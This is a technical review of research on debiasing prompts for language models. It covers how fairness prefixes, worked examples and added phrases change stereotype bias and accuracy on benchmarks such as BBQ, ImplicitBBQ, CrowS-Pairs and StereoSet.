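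*StereoTales* (2026) compared different wordings of the request. Its researchers had 23 models write stories from 3,555 prompts, then counted the statistically significant associations between social groups and traits and sorted them into harmful and benign. Asking for "a focus on fairness and objectivity" made essentially no difference. Asking for a story that "does not propagate or rely on stereotypes" reduced harmful associations, and the pattern held across models. The paper attributes the reduction to the explicit prohibition. Hida and colleagues' result suggests a slightly different explanation, that the second request worked because it named the fault to avoid, while the first didn't specify what would make a story unfair.

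A vague request sometimes helps, though. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, added "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the prompt. When the models estimated salaries, this usually reduced the differences between demographic groups. But it made almost no difference on DeepSeek V3.2 in English, and it made GLM 5.1 more biased in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In a hiring test, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found neither of its two wordings consistently better than the other or than the baseline.

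*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) reports the least encouraging result for recent models. The researchers asked models to invent user profiles, 20 at a time, and measured how strongly each of four identity attributes (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) was associated with each of four social ones (class, education, occupation and interests), which gives 16 pairings. Their measure, a scaled version of Cramér's V, is 0 when the two attributes in a pairing are unrelated, for example when women and men have the same mix of jobs. They then added to the prompt a request to represent diversity in gender, age, ethnicity and other respects, followed by "Avoid stereotypes and keep descriptions neutral and inclusive".

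The addition did not significantly reduce the association in any of the 16 pairings. The comparison appears to cover only six models, three from the GPT-5 family and three from Mistral, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement. Even so, the p-values do not look like those of a small benefit hidden by noise. Cao and colleagues say they tested for a reduction in bias, which suggests that the test was one-sided. If so, the average association went up in the 14 pairings with p-values above 0.5. Telling the model to act as an expert in user research had no significant benefit either.

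The wording may be part of the explanation. Asking for diversity affects who appears in the set, but the study measured which jobs each group was given. Twenty profiles can include every group and many occupations and still put all the lesbian characters in creative jobs. The original prompt also already asked for "diverse" profiles, so the debiasing text had less to add. The instruction to avoid stereotypes did address how jobs were assigned, but it produced no measurable gain, unlike the similar wording in *StereoTales*.

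### Stating a condition

The prefix in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) adds a rule to the usual statement of attitude. Its first sentence says that we should treat people equally, regardless of age, race, religion and six other attributes. The second gives the rule: if the information needed for an answer is missing, "we should choose the unknown option" and not fall back on stereotypes.

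The instruction "Be unbiased" leaves the model to work out what fairness requires of each answer. A rule for prompts that lack necessary information is more specific, because it states both when it applies and how the model should answer. The writer of a fixed prefix cannot see the prompts it will be used with, and such a rule partly solves this problem by making the required answer depend on the prompt. The model still has to judge correctly whether the information is missing.

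Si and colleagues tested the prefix on BBQ with a GPT-3-family model from OpenAI. To make the test harder, they included eight worked examples in the prompt, all ambiguous questions with the stereotyped answer given as correct. Without the prefix, the model followed the examples and got 2.6% of the ambiguous questions right. With the prefix, accuracy rose to 96.6%, and the bias score on those questions fell from 24.7 to 1.9 (out of 100). But accuracy on disambiguated questions, whose text does contain the answer, fell from 97.3% to 51.5%, presumably because the model applied the rule to many of them too.

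The first figures are striking, but the prefix fits the benchmark very closely. On the ambiguous questions, the rule effectively tells the model the correct answer. Si and colleagues tested the attitude and the rule only together, so it is unclear how much the attitude contributed. The rule also applies only to tasks where the model can decline to choose, so it doesn't help with continuing a sentence such as "The woman worked as".

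### Adding examples

Worked examples can change the result as much as a prefix can. Si and colleagues also varied the eight examples, with no debiasing text at all:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 43.2% | 3.7 |
| Balanced mixture | 96.8% | 76.0% | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous, answer "unknown" | 99.9% | 13.2% | 0.0 |
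| Ambiguous, stereotyped answer | 2.6% | 97.3% | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous, counter-stereotyped answer | 2.5% | 97.0% | 23.6 |

In the last row, eight examples that contradicted stereotypes left the model almost as biased *towards* stereotypes as eight that confirmed them. The model evidently learned from the examples to name a person every time, and its existing bias then determined which person it named. Someone who adds a few examples of women engineers and male nurses to a prefix to balance the model could get the same result.

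The balanced mixture contained both ambiguous and disambiguated questions, with answers that sometimes fitted the stereotype and sometimes did not. It matched the prefix's accuracy on ambiguous questions and did much better on disambiguated ones (76.0% against 51.5%), though the prefix had to counteract misleading examples. The mixture shows the model both when to answer and when not to, but it takes up much more of the prompt and requires the writer to know what form the questions will take.

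### System prompt or beside the question

Chat models usually accept a system prompt, which is text that the service's operator places before the whole conversation. A debiasing prefix can go there or directly beside the user's question. *RupeeBias* and *StereoTales* used the system prompt. Si and colleagues put their text before each question, and Ganguli and colleagues put theirs after it. None of these studies compared the same debiasing text in the system prompt and beside the question.

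*Position is Power* (2025) offers indirect evidence that a prefix's position matters. The study tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of the user's social group, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models described the groups more negatively when the information was in the system prompt, and their rankings for allocating resources tended to move further from the baseline. The descriptions did not ask for fairness, so the result cannot show which position suits a debiasing prefix. It does mean that a prefix tested in one position needs to be tested again before it is used in the other.

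### Drafting and choosing a prefix

The evidence suggests that a prefix naming stereotypes will probably work better than one asking for fairness in general, and that naming the attribute helps if the writer knows which one is relevant. If the task allows the model to decline, the prefix can say when it should. For questions about short texts, a first draft might read: "Do not rely on stereotypes about gender. If the text does not contain the answer, choose 'unknown'. If it does, give that answer." The last sentence is an addition to Si and colleagues' rule. It is meant to limit the loss on disambiguated questions, but this would need testing.

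A writer can't choose a prefix from the published scores. Furniturewala and colleagues' ranking comes mostly from models that continue text, and the sentence that helped most models in *RupeeBias* made GLM 5.1 worse. It is safer to write several candidates, test them on the model that will use them, in the exact format and position planned, and compare them with a baseline. The best candidate will look good partly by luck, so the writer should choose it on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

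## Testing one prefix on different kinds of bias

A prefix that works on one set of prompts may fail on another because the prompts need different corrections. The bias can differ in the attribute it concerns, its direction and its size. Since the prefix stays the same, the model has to detect the bias each prompt brings out and correct it by the right amount.

Real models do skew in opposite directions on different prompts. GPT-2's gender bias changed direction between prompts about jobs and prompts about reputation. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) reports another case in text-to-image systems. For "a smiling person", more than 80% of the people in the images had one of the two lightest of six skin types. For "a person suspected of a crime", the images leaned towards the three darkest. An instruction to show darker skin would reduce the bias in the first set of images but increase it in the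 second.

### Why a constant push cannot correct every prompt

Suppose a model continues each of the three sentences below with either "she" or "he". Nothing in the sentences indicates gender, so each pronoun should ideally have a probability of 50%. Suppose also that a prefix always divides the odds of "she" (its probability divided by that of "he") by four.

| Prompt | "She" without the prefix | "She" with the prefix | Correction needed |
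|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" | 80% | 50% | divide the odds by 4 |
| "The teacher said that" | 60% | 27% | divide the odds by 1.5 |
| "The engineer said that" | 20% | 6% | multiply the odds by 4 |

The prefix corrects the nurse sentence exactly. In the teacher sentence, it turns a mild skew towards "she" into a stronger one towards "he", and it makes the engineer sentence more stereotyped. Strengthening or weakening the prefix's effect doesn't help, because the nurse and engineer sentences need corrections in opposite directions.

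Dividing the odds by a fixed number is the same as adding a constant to their logarithm:

log-odds with the push = log-odds without it + c

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a formula of this kind for activation editing, where c is the strength of the edit multiplied by a constant and does not depend on the input.

A prefix could instead push away from whichever pronoun the stereotype favours. That would correct the bias for both "nurse" and "engineer", but a push of the same strength would still overcorrect for "teacher". The model would also have to identify the favoured pronoun in each sentence, so it would already be doing part of the adaptation.

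### How a fixed prefix can act as a general rule

The objection to this argument is that a fixed prefix need not have the same effect on every input. "Translate into French" is also a fixed text, yet it produces a different output for every sentence, because the model processes the instruction and the sentence together. "Do not rely on stereotypes" could work the same way, with the model applying one rule to each case.

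Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, showed something similar in a very small model. They trained it on four tasks with lists of numbers: sorting them in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. When nothing indicated which task to do, the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. They then trained a separate soft prefix for each task. Accuracy rose to between 90% and 98%, even though each prefix stayed the same for every list.

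Another of their models had learned only to sort in ascending order. No trained prefix could make it sort in descending order (0% accuracy), while retraining its weights reached 85%. So a prefix can select a skill the model has, but may not be able to create one. If this carries over to debiasing, a prefix will work where the model has already learned to recognise and correct the stereotype. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that prompting has limits that only a change to the weights can overcome.

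Petrov and colleagues' mathematics supports both sides of the argument. A language model processes text in layers. In an attention layer, it combines information from different tokens, and attention weights determine how much each token contributes. For a one-token prefix at the first such layer, the output at each position of the prompt is

output with prefix = α × v + (1 − α) × output without prefix

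Here v is a vector (a list of numbers) that depends only on the prefix, and α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The prompt affects α but not v, so at this layer the prefix always pushes towards the same point, with a strength that depends on the prompt. But the result feeds into later layers, where it changes which parts of the prompt receive attention. Because that change depends on the prompt, a fixed prefix can have very different effects on different prompts.

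Other work also suggests that the strength of a prompt's effect varies. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) shows that a prompt would amount to a constant push inside the model if its effect had a single direction and the same strength at every token. In the paper's test of a prompt meant to make Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic, the strength varied significantly from token to token. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes can change attention patterns considerably, and more so when the prefix is long relative to the input. A one-sentence debiasing prefix may therefore have less effect in front of a long document than in front of a short question.

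There is still a limit to how much a prefix can specify. Petrov and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary of three tokens, which allows only three one-token prefixes but 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each of the three one-token prompts. Most of these assignments are therefore impossible to produce with a one-token prefix. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove more generally that for some sets of prompts, no model of the standard type can produce every possible set of answers with a hard prompt, even if the prompt's length can grow polynomially with the answers' length.

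A good debiasing prefix is still possible under this result, since debiasing requires one particular set of answers, not every possible set. But the result is a reason not to write a separate correction for every kind of bias into the prefix. Yu and colleagues also prove that when a prompt is far longer than the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to different queries of the same length. A short general rule avoids both problems, but the model then has to supply whatever the rule leaves out.

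### Evidence that would decide between a push and a rule

The two accounts predict different results when the same prefix is tested on many kinds of prompt. Let b be a prompt's skew without the prefix and b′ its skew with the prefix, both measured in log-odds. For example, positive values might mean a skew towards "she" and negative values a skew towards "he".

- A constant push gives b′ = b + c. Prompts skewed one way improve, and prompts skewed the other way get worse.
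- A rule that the model applies everywhere gives b′ = k × b, with k between 0 and 1. Every skew shrinks towards zero, and large ones shrink by more.
- A rule that the model applies only to biases it recognises gives a mixture. Some skews shrink, and the rest stay where they were.

The test needs prompts with skews in both directions. If every prompt leans the same way, a push and a rule can both reduce the skew and may give similar results. The test also needs two separate baseline runs. When a prompt looks very skewed in one run, this is partly due to chance, so it will tend to look less skewed in the next run even if the prefix does nothing, and that drop would look like the effect of a rule. Using one run to sort the prompts by skew and the other to measure the change avoids this problem.

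Each kind of bias needs enough test prompts of its own, because a prefix that works on a sample of gender prompts may fail on prompts about caste. Yu and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. Someone who has searched through all possible 20-token prefixes, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, would need about 176,000 test prompts to be 95% sure that the measured success rate is within ten percentage points of the true one. Comparing a dozen handwritten prefixes takes only about 310 prompts for each kind of bias, according to a standard calculation.

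No published study of debiasing prefixes seems to have run exactly this test, but some results fit one account better than the other. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), instructions to avoid bias made recommendations fairer overall, but some models over-adjusted towards one group, for instance by recommending news about women's empowerment. A push that is too strong for some prompts would have this effect. So would treating groups differently when it is inappropriate, which models did in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) after prompts encouraged them to treat groups differently when appropriate.

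In *RupeeBias*, however, the fairness instruction had only a modest effect on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already had relatively little bias. A rule would have this effect, although comparing different models is weaker evidence than comparing different prompts on one model.

### Regard for gender, race and sexual orientation

Furniturewala and colleagues tested the same two prefixes on three attributes and measured regard separately for each. A negative score means the model wrote less favourably about women than men, about Black people than White people, or about gay people than straight people. The last column is the average of the three scores, ignoring their signs.

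| Model | Prefix | Gender | Race | Orientation | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| | Instruction | 0.03 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| | Role | 0.03 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | None | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| | Instruction | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 | 0.15 |
| | Role | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| MPT-Instruct | None | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
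| | Instruction | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| | Role | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2 | None | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| | Instruction | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0.31 |
| | Role | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.18 | 0.09 |

On Mistral, the instruction prefix almost removed the racial difference (from −0.21 to −0.03) but tripled the difference for sexual orientation (from −0.10 to −0.31). The average hardly moved, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the prefix did nothing. On Llama-2, the same prefix increased the differences for all three attributes, and the average rose from 0.08 to 0.31.

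Both prefixes name gender, race and religion but cover sexual orientation only under "any other sensitive attribute". That might explain the result on Mistral, but not the others. With the instruction prefix, the scores for orientation moved closer to 0 on GPT-J and MPT-Instruct, while the scores for the named attributes got worse on Llama-2.

With the instruction prefix, the three scores for MPT-Instruct rose by 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05. A constant push would produce similar increases like these, but a rule could also explain them because all three scores started out negative. Only GPT-J had clear skews in opposite directions. The instruction moved its positive gender score and negative orientation score closer to 0, as a rule would, and left its race score unchanged.

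Many of these changes could be noise. If each score comes from one run of 100 texts per group, the standard error of a change is about 0.16, which is close to the improvement on race for Mistral and not far below the deterioration on orientation. Furniturewala and colleagues repeated some runs, so the real error may be smaller. The paper's significance marks are little help, because even Llama-2's baseline score of 0.00 for orientation has one. The deterioration on Llama-2 is the most convincing result, because its three scores fell by 0.23 on average, more than twice the standard error of that average.

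### Stated and implied identity

If the model has to recognise a bias before it can correct it, a prefix should work less well when the prompt only hints at someone's group. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImplicitBBQ* by rewriting BBQ questions. A question might begin "Person A has wrinkles. Person B has smooth skin." instead of calling people old or young. The benchmark covers age, gender, region, religion, socioeconomic status and caste.

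The researchers took 140 candidate cues from a database of common associations and asked 110 people which group, if any, each one suggested. They kept the 60 cues on which people substantially agreed. They excluded race because none of its cues met that standard. Combining the cues with 760 ambiguous contexts gave about 8,000 ambiguous questions and a similar number of disambiguated ones.

Without a debiasing prefix, the eight open-weight models tested had an average bias score of 0.05 on ambiguous questions that stated the group and 0.31 on those that implied it through cues. Accuracy fell from 87% to 27%. The new format did not cause the drop, since accuracy was at least 93% when the cues were irrelevant, such as "Person A has a blue pen". Among the implied attributes, caste had the highest average bias (0.60), followed by socioeconomic status (0.43), age (0.30), region (0.15) and religion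 (0.11). The paper calls gender the least affected, though three models scored above 0.3 on it.

Vedula and colleagues then added a "safety prompt", in which they told the model to act as an unbiased question-answering agent, not to rely on stereotypical assumptions, and to answer "Unknown" when the context was ambiguous or lacked enough information. Average implicit bias across the eight open-weight models fell by 59%, to 0.13. The reduction was 90% for Qwen3-32B but only 40% for Qwen2.5-7B and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B.

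The remaining bias also differed between attributes. These are the scores of two models on ambiguous questions with the safety prompt:

| Attribute | Llama-3.1-8B, stated | Llama-3.1-8B, implied | GPT-OSS-120B, stated | GPT-OSS-120B, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Caste | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Region | −0.07 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
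| Religion | −0.01 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

On GPT-OSS-120B, the safety prompt cut implied gender bias by 88%, from 0.32 to 0.04. The same prompt cut implied caste bias by at most 38%, to 0.44, since implied caste bias without the prompt was between 0.49 and 0.71 on every open-weight model. Bias was also higher in every row when the question implied the group, which fits the idea that recognition limits what the prefix can do.

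The caste results are harder to interpret than those for the other attributes. Only six caste cues remained, and the only one for Dalits, the group at the bottom of the hierarchy, was "is outcast". This phrase describes someone's low standing as well as hinting at a caste, so a model might respond to the low standing rather than the caste. But the wording of the cues can't fully explain the bias, because the two models in the table also showed considerable bias when the question stated the caste.

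The three closed models did much better. With the safety prompt, implied caste bias fell from 0.23 to 0.02 on Claude 4.5 Haiku and from 0.15 to 0.01 on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and it was 0.08 on GPT-5-mini. The researchers tested these models on only 600 questions in total, but the results, like those for Qwen3-32B, suggest that a fixed prefix can work across attributes if the model is good enough at applying it. *Bias after Prompting* also concludes that better reasoning can make debiasing prompts considerably more effective.

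Ambiguous questions are a favourable test for a fixed prefix, because a constant push towards "unknown" would do well on them whatever the attribute and whichever way the model leans. GPT-OSS-120B answered "unknown" to 94% of the implied gender questions and 42% of the implied caste questions. When it chose a person in the caste questions, about 88% of its choices were stereotyped. Vedula and colleagues left "unknown" answers out of their accuracy score for disambiguated questions, so their results don't show how many answerable questions the safety prompt led models to refuse.

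In a separate test, Vedula and colleagues gave the models five worked examples from the dataset, which reduced average implicit bias by 79%, to 0.06. Gender, region, religion and socioeconomic status all ended at 0.04 or below, but caste still averaged 0.23, and scored 0.56 on Llama-3.3-70B. The caste average was less than three times the average for age, which was about 0.085 according to the paper's detailed scores, although the paper describes caste as more than four times as high as any other attribute. Caste was still the most resistant attribute, even with examples showing the models what to do.

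### A role prompt and two dialects

A prompt can also suggest a person's group through the way they write. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* used 15 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. Three models did eight tasks for each sentence, such as choosing adjectives for the writer, suggesting a job or deciding whether to trust the writer. Another language model rated the bias of each answer from 1 to 10.

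The role prompt, which told the models to judge content and not dialect, narrowed the gap on Claude Haiku 4.5 but not on the other two models:

| Model | Prompt | Standard American English | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Baseline | 4.21 | 6.24 | 2.03 |
| | Role | 2.67 | 3.34 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 | Baseline | 2.33 | 3.52 | 1.19 |
| | Role | 2.08 | 3.55 | 1.47 |
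| Phi-4 Mini | Baseline | 1.83 | 2.08 | 0.25 |
| | Role | 1.63 | 1.92 | 0.29 |

With the prefix, Claude Haiku no longer used the adjectives "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid" for writers of African American English. When it had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose software engineer for 6 of these 15 writers, up from 1. On Llama 3.2, ratings improved only for Standard American English, which already had better ratings. The number of African American English writers the model would trust with an important task fell from 7 to 4 out of 15, while the number for Standard American English stayed at 11.

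With 120 answers per dialect, the change in the gap has a standard error of roughly 0.5 on Claude Haiku and 0.4 on Llama 3.2. The improvement of 1.36 on Claude Haiku is therefore probably real, but the widening of 0.28 on Llama 3.2 could easily be chance. The ratings also come from a language model that may share the stereotypes it is rating, and the paper calls the study exploratory. Still, Llama 3.2 showed no sign of improvement even though the prompt named the exact feature it had to ignore.

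## Prompts where the facts or the group should change the answer

Some prompts need no debiasing. If a text says that the woman is the nurse, the right answer to "Who is the nurse?" is the woman, even though that fits a stereotype. Sometimes the law treats groups differently, as when it lets a synagogue consider religion in choosing its director. In such cases, a prefix that pushes the model towards "unknown" or equal treatment can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

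### What a fixed instruction costs on disambiguated questions

Bae and colleagues tested two fixed instructions on 1,800 ambiguous and 1,800 disambiguated BBQ questions. One was Si and colleagues' text, which asks for equal treatment and tells the model to choose "unknown" when information is missing. These are the accuracies for three of the eight models:

| Model | Ambiguous, baseline | Ambiguous, with text | Disambiguated, baseline | Disambiguated, with text |
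|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 (11B) | 48.35% | 90.37% | 96.26% | 85.74% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.70% | 84.59% | 84.63% | 57.22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.35% | 83.80% | 66.07% | 18.61% |

All three models improved greatly on ambiguous questions but got worse on disambiguated ones. The decline was smallest for FLAN-T5 and largest for Llama-3-8B, the base version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The rule about "unknown" explains only part of the loss. The other instruction was "Remove bias from your answer by answering the question with a single letter", which doesn't mention missing information. Averaged over the eight models, it still lowered disambiguated accuracy from 72.60% to 58.88%, compared with 46.89% for Si and colleagues' text.

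The bias score gave no warning of this. With Si and colleagues' text, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on disambiguated questions was 7.00 (out of 100), almost the same as the baseline of 7.02. (The paper's opening table gives 10.38, but its detailed results show that this score belongs to the shorter instruction.)

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how many questions lack an answer, which was half of them in this test. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 53 percentage points on ambiguous questions and lost 27 on disambiguated ones, so its overall accuracy would improve only if more than about 34% of the questions were ambiguous. A service that answers questions about documents its users supply may well fall below that share.

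### A push towards "unknown"

Yang, Zhan and colleagues recorded how many wrong answers the models gave and which ones. After each BBQ question, they added "The answer that does not contain bias about [attribute] is:". This is not strictly a debiasing prefix, since it follows the question and the attribute changes. It also has an advantage over a prefix because it names the bias to look for.

| Model | Added text | Ambiguous: "unknown" (correct) | Disambiguated: correct | Disambiguated: "unknown" | Disambiguated: wrong person |
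|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | None | 44.88% | 43.96% | 31.21% | 24.83% |
| | Phrase | 57.73% | 33.25% | 42.35% | 24.40% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 35.85% | 77.30% | 13.40% | 9.30% |
| | Phrase | 90.04% | 17.12% | 77.08% | 5.80% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 78.62% | 89.13% | 7.08% | 3.79% |
| | Phrase | 93.24% | 52.65% | 44.49% | 2.86% |

With the phrase, Mistral looked almost perfect on ambiguous questions, but it also answered "unknown" to 77% of the questions whose text contained the answer. Its bias score on those questions improved from 4.69 to 3.10.

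The phrase's effect looks much more like a constant push toward "unknown" than a rule about missing information, which would have made that answer more common on ambiguous questions and kept it rare on disambiguated ones. Mistral's odds of answering "unknown" rose about 16-fold on ambiguous questions and 22-fold on disambiguated ones. Llama2's odds rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 on both. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose about 4-fold and 11-fold, so the increase was larger on the questions where "unknown" is wrong. These figures are rough because they are calculated from the totals instead of question by question.

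Activation editing can have the same effect. When Li and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, the model switched to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions and 20.8% of disambiguated ones.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues also tried two multi-step methods. In one, the model answered, was instructed to remove bias, and answered again. In the other, from Ganguli and colleagues, it first reasoned about how to avoid stereotypes. With the reasoning step, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 97.96% of ambiguous questions right and kept more of its accuracy on disambiguated ones, though at 71.45% it was still 18 points below the baseline. Answering again raised Llama2's accuracy on disambiguated questions from 43.96% to 55.07% but lowered its accuracy on ambiguous ones by ten points.

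### Removing the "unknown" option

Yang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with only the two people as options, to see what the phrase did apart from producing "unknown". Models could still decline to answer, but Mistral rarely did. The stereotyped share of its answers to ambiguous questions fell from 58% to 51%, so the phrase did weaken the model's preference. But on disambiguated questions, Mistral named the wrong person 30.13% of the time, up from 12.02%. The bias score on these questions was close to 0, so the mistakes went with and against the stereotype about equally often. The phrase seems to have made the model worse at using the text, rather than making it avoid stereotyped answers even when they were correct.

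Even without an "unknown" option, GPT-3.5-Turbo declined to answer 80.34% of the ambiguous questions. Adding the phrase reduced this to 39.02% and raised stereotyped answers from 13.76% to 34.24%, presumably because the phrase implies that one of the options is unbiased and so encouraged the model to pick one. A phrase that works well when "unknown" is available can therefore increase stereotyping when it is not.

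Llama2's results say little about debiasing. With two options, it got about half of the disambiguated questions right, which is what guessing would achieve.

The researchers then tested three newer models on CrowS-Pairs, turned into multiple-choice questions. This time they included Si and colleagues' text as well as the phrase. With an "unknown" option, both made the models choose it much more often. Without the option, the stereotyped share of the answers given, calculated from the paper's figures, was as follows:

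| Model | No added text | Si and colleagues' text | Phrase naming the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65% | 67% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66% | 62% | 50% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 64% | 60% | 47% |

Si and colleagues' text changed the models' preferences very little, so most of its benefit seems to depend on the "unknown" option. The phrase that names the attribute brought all three models close to an even split. CrowS-Pairs has no disambiguated questions, so these results don't show whether the newer models would lose accuracy on such questions.

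### The loss on StereoSet

StereoSet shows a different drawback, a lower language-modelling score, which means the models chose an unrelated option more often. For example, the unrelated option after "He is an Arab from the Middle East" is "My dog wants a walk".

Adding the phrase lowered Mistral's language-modelling score from 73.25 to 46.83 on items like this, where the options are whole sentences, and from 68.36 to 54.03 on items with a blank to fill in. Llama2's scores fell by 11 and 7 points. In a version where the models picked an option, Mistral chose the unrelated sentence 29% of the time, up from 11% without the phrase. The model may have followed the phrase literally, since the sentence about the dog arguably is the answer that contains no bias about race, but that sentence is useless as a continuation.

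The stereotype scores also suggest that the phrase shifts answers by a similar amount whether or not there is a skew to correct. On the fill-in items, Mistral's score fell from 62.02 to the ideal of 50.00. On the whole-sentence items, it started at 50.22, which needed no correction, and fell to 33.98. Llama2's score similarly fell from 59.60 to 50.07 on one set and from 49.27 to 41.14 on the other.

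### Whether the models can recognise bias

Yang, Zhan and colleagues used a "self-diagnosis" task to test whether models can recognise bias. They showed a model a BBQ text, its question and an answer, and asked whether these contained bias.

In one example, a woman and a man have both missed a lot of work, and the question is whose job is suffering because of family obligations. The ambiguous version gives "the woman" as the answer, which is an assumption, so the model should say yes. The other version adds that the man's child has needed extra care and gives "the man" as the answer, so the model should say no.

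Llama2-7B-Chat called over 90% of the unbiased answers biased. On questions about physical appearance, it found bias in 99.37% of the biased cases and 96.57% of the unbiased ones, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did somewhat better, at 89.21% and 78.93%. Rewording the question lowered its false positive rate to 59.52% at best.

This test may exaggerate the problem. Its question covered bias in the "context and response" together, and some BBQ texts do describe people in stereotyped ways. All the passages were also about social groups, so the results can't distinguish oversensitivity to groups from a general tendency to answer yes.

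Bae and colleagues asked models a more neutral question, whether the text contained enough information to answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged 94.4% of ambiguous questions correctly but only 34.2% of disambiguated ones. It usually said that the disambiguated texts lacked the information, although without a prefix it had answered 84.63% of those questions correctly. GPT-4 did much better, judging 99.3% of ambiguous and 83.7% of disambiguated questions correctly.

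These results help explain why a rule about missing information can shift answers even when nothing is missing. If a model classifies nearly every prompt as lacking information, it will apply the rule to nearly every question. Better wording can't fully fix that, because the error is in how the model classifies the prompt.

### When "unknown" is the better mistake

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which unfairly penalizes prefixes that make a model more cautious. Many BBQ questions ask who committed a crime or who is bad at a job. Naming the wrong person could cause real harm, while an unnecessary "unknown" may only mean that the user has to reread the text. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* similarly argues that refusing is probably the right answer when an existing benchmark asks whether a particular patient should receive an organ.

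Yang, Zhan and colleagues' figures can be used to calculate when the phrase is worth using. If half the questions are ambiguous, it is worth using on Mistral when naming the wrong person is at least 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary "unknown". If only a tenth are ambiguous, a wrong name has to be about 7 times as bad. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, the thresholds are about 2.4 and 15. Caution is therefore easiest to justify when a weak model is asked many ambiguous questions about serious matters.

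Answering "unknown" when the facts give the answer can also cause harm. If a file records that a tenant reported harassment and the model says it can't tell who reported it, the tenant loses the benefit of the record.

Most of these models are old. Llama2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct date from 2023, and GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2022. Accuracy also fell in tests on somewhat newer models. Bae and colleagues reported that Si and colleagues' text lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 87.05% to 67.05% over both kinds of question. The two kinds were equally common, so if accuracy on ambiguous questions did not fall, accuracy on disambiguated questions must have fallen by at least 40 points. On Llama-3.1-70B, also from 2024, Chen and colleagues' plain instruction lowered accuracy by ten points.

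Newer models may also gain less from a prefix. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered 84.3% of ambiguous questions correctly without any debiasing method, but only 26.1% with its reasoning switched off. If a model already recognises most unanswerable questions by reasoning, a prefix can add little on those and may still make the model less accurate on answerable ones.

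### When groups should be treated differently

BBQ's disambiguated questions give facts about individuals, but other questions depend on facts about the groups themselves. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues) uses the term "difference awareness" for the ability to treat groups differently when appropriate. In one of its examples, a shop forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads. Asked which the shop may forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab, a model should answer the cap rather than treat both the same, because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice.

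They separate two kinds of question:

- Descriptive questions have a factual answer. Examples are which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, or which religious minorities face persecution in a given country.
- Normative questions depend on values. Examples are whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

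A wrong answer to a descriptive question is a factual error, while a wrong answer to a normative question is one that conflicts with the values the researchers chose. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark some of the normative answers differently. The researchers state their values and advise against averaging scores across the question sets.

They built four sets of each kind, with 2,000 questions per set. In half of each set, the groups should be treated differently, and in the other half they should be treated the same. Two scores measure the results:

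DiffAware = correct answers where groups differ / all questions where groups differ

CtxtAware = correct answers where groups differ / (the same correct answers + answers that wrongly single out a group where both should be treated the same)

Suppose a model correctly singles out a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where it should, and also singles one out in 200 of the 1,000 where it should not. Its DiffAware is 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. If a prompt raises these counts to 800 and 500, DiffAware rises to 0.80 but CtxtAware falls to 0.62. The model now singles out a group more often, but a smaller share of those answers are correct.

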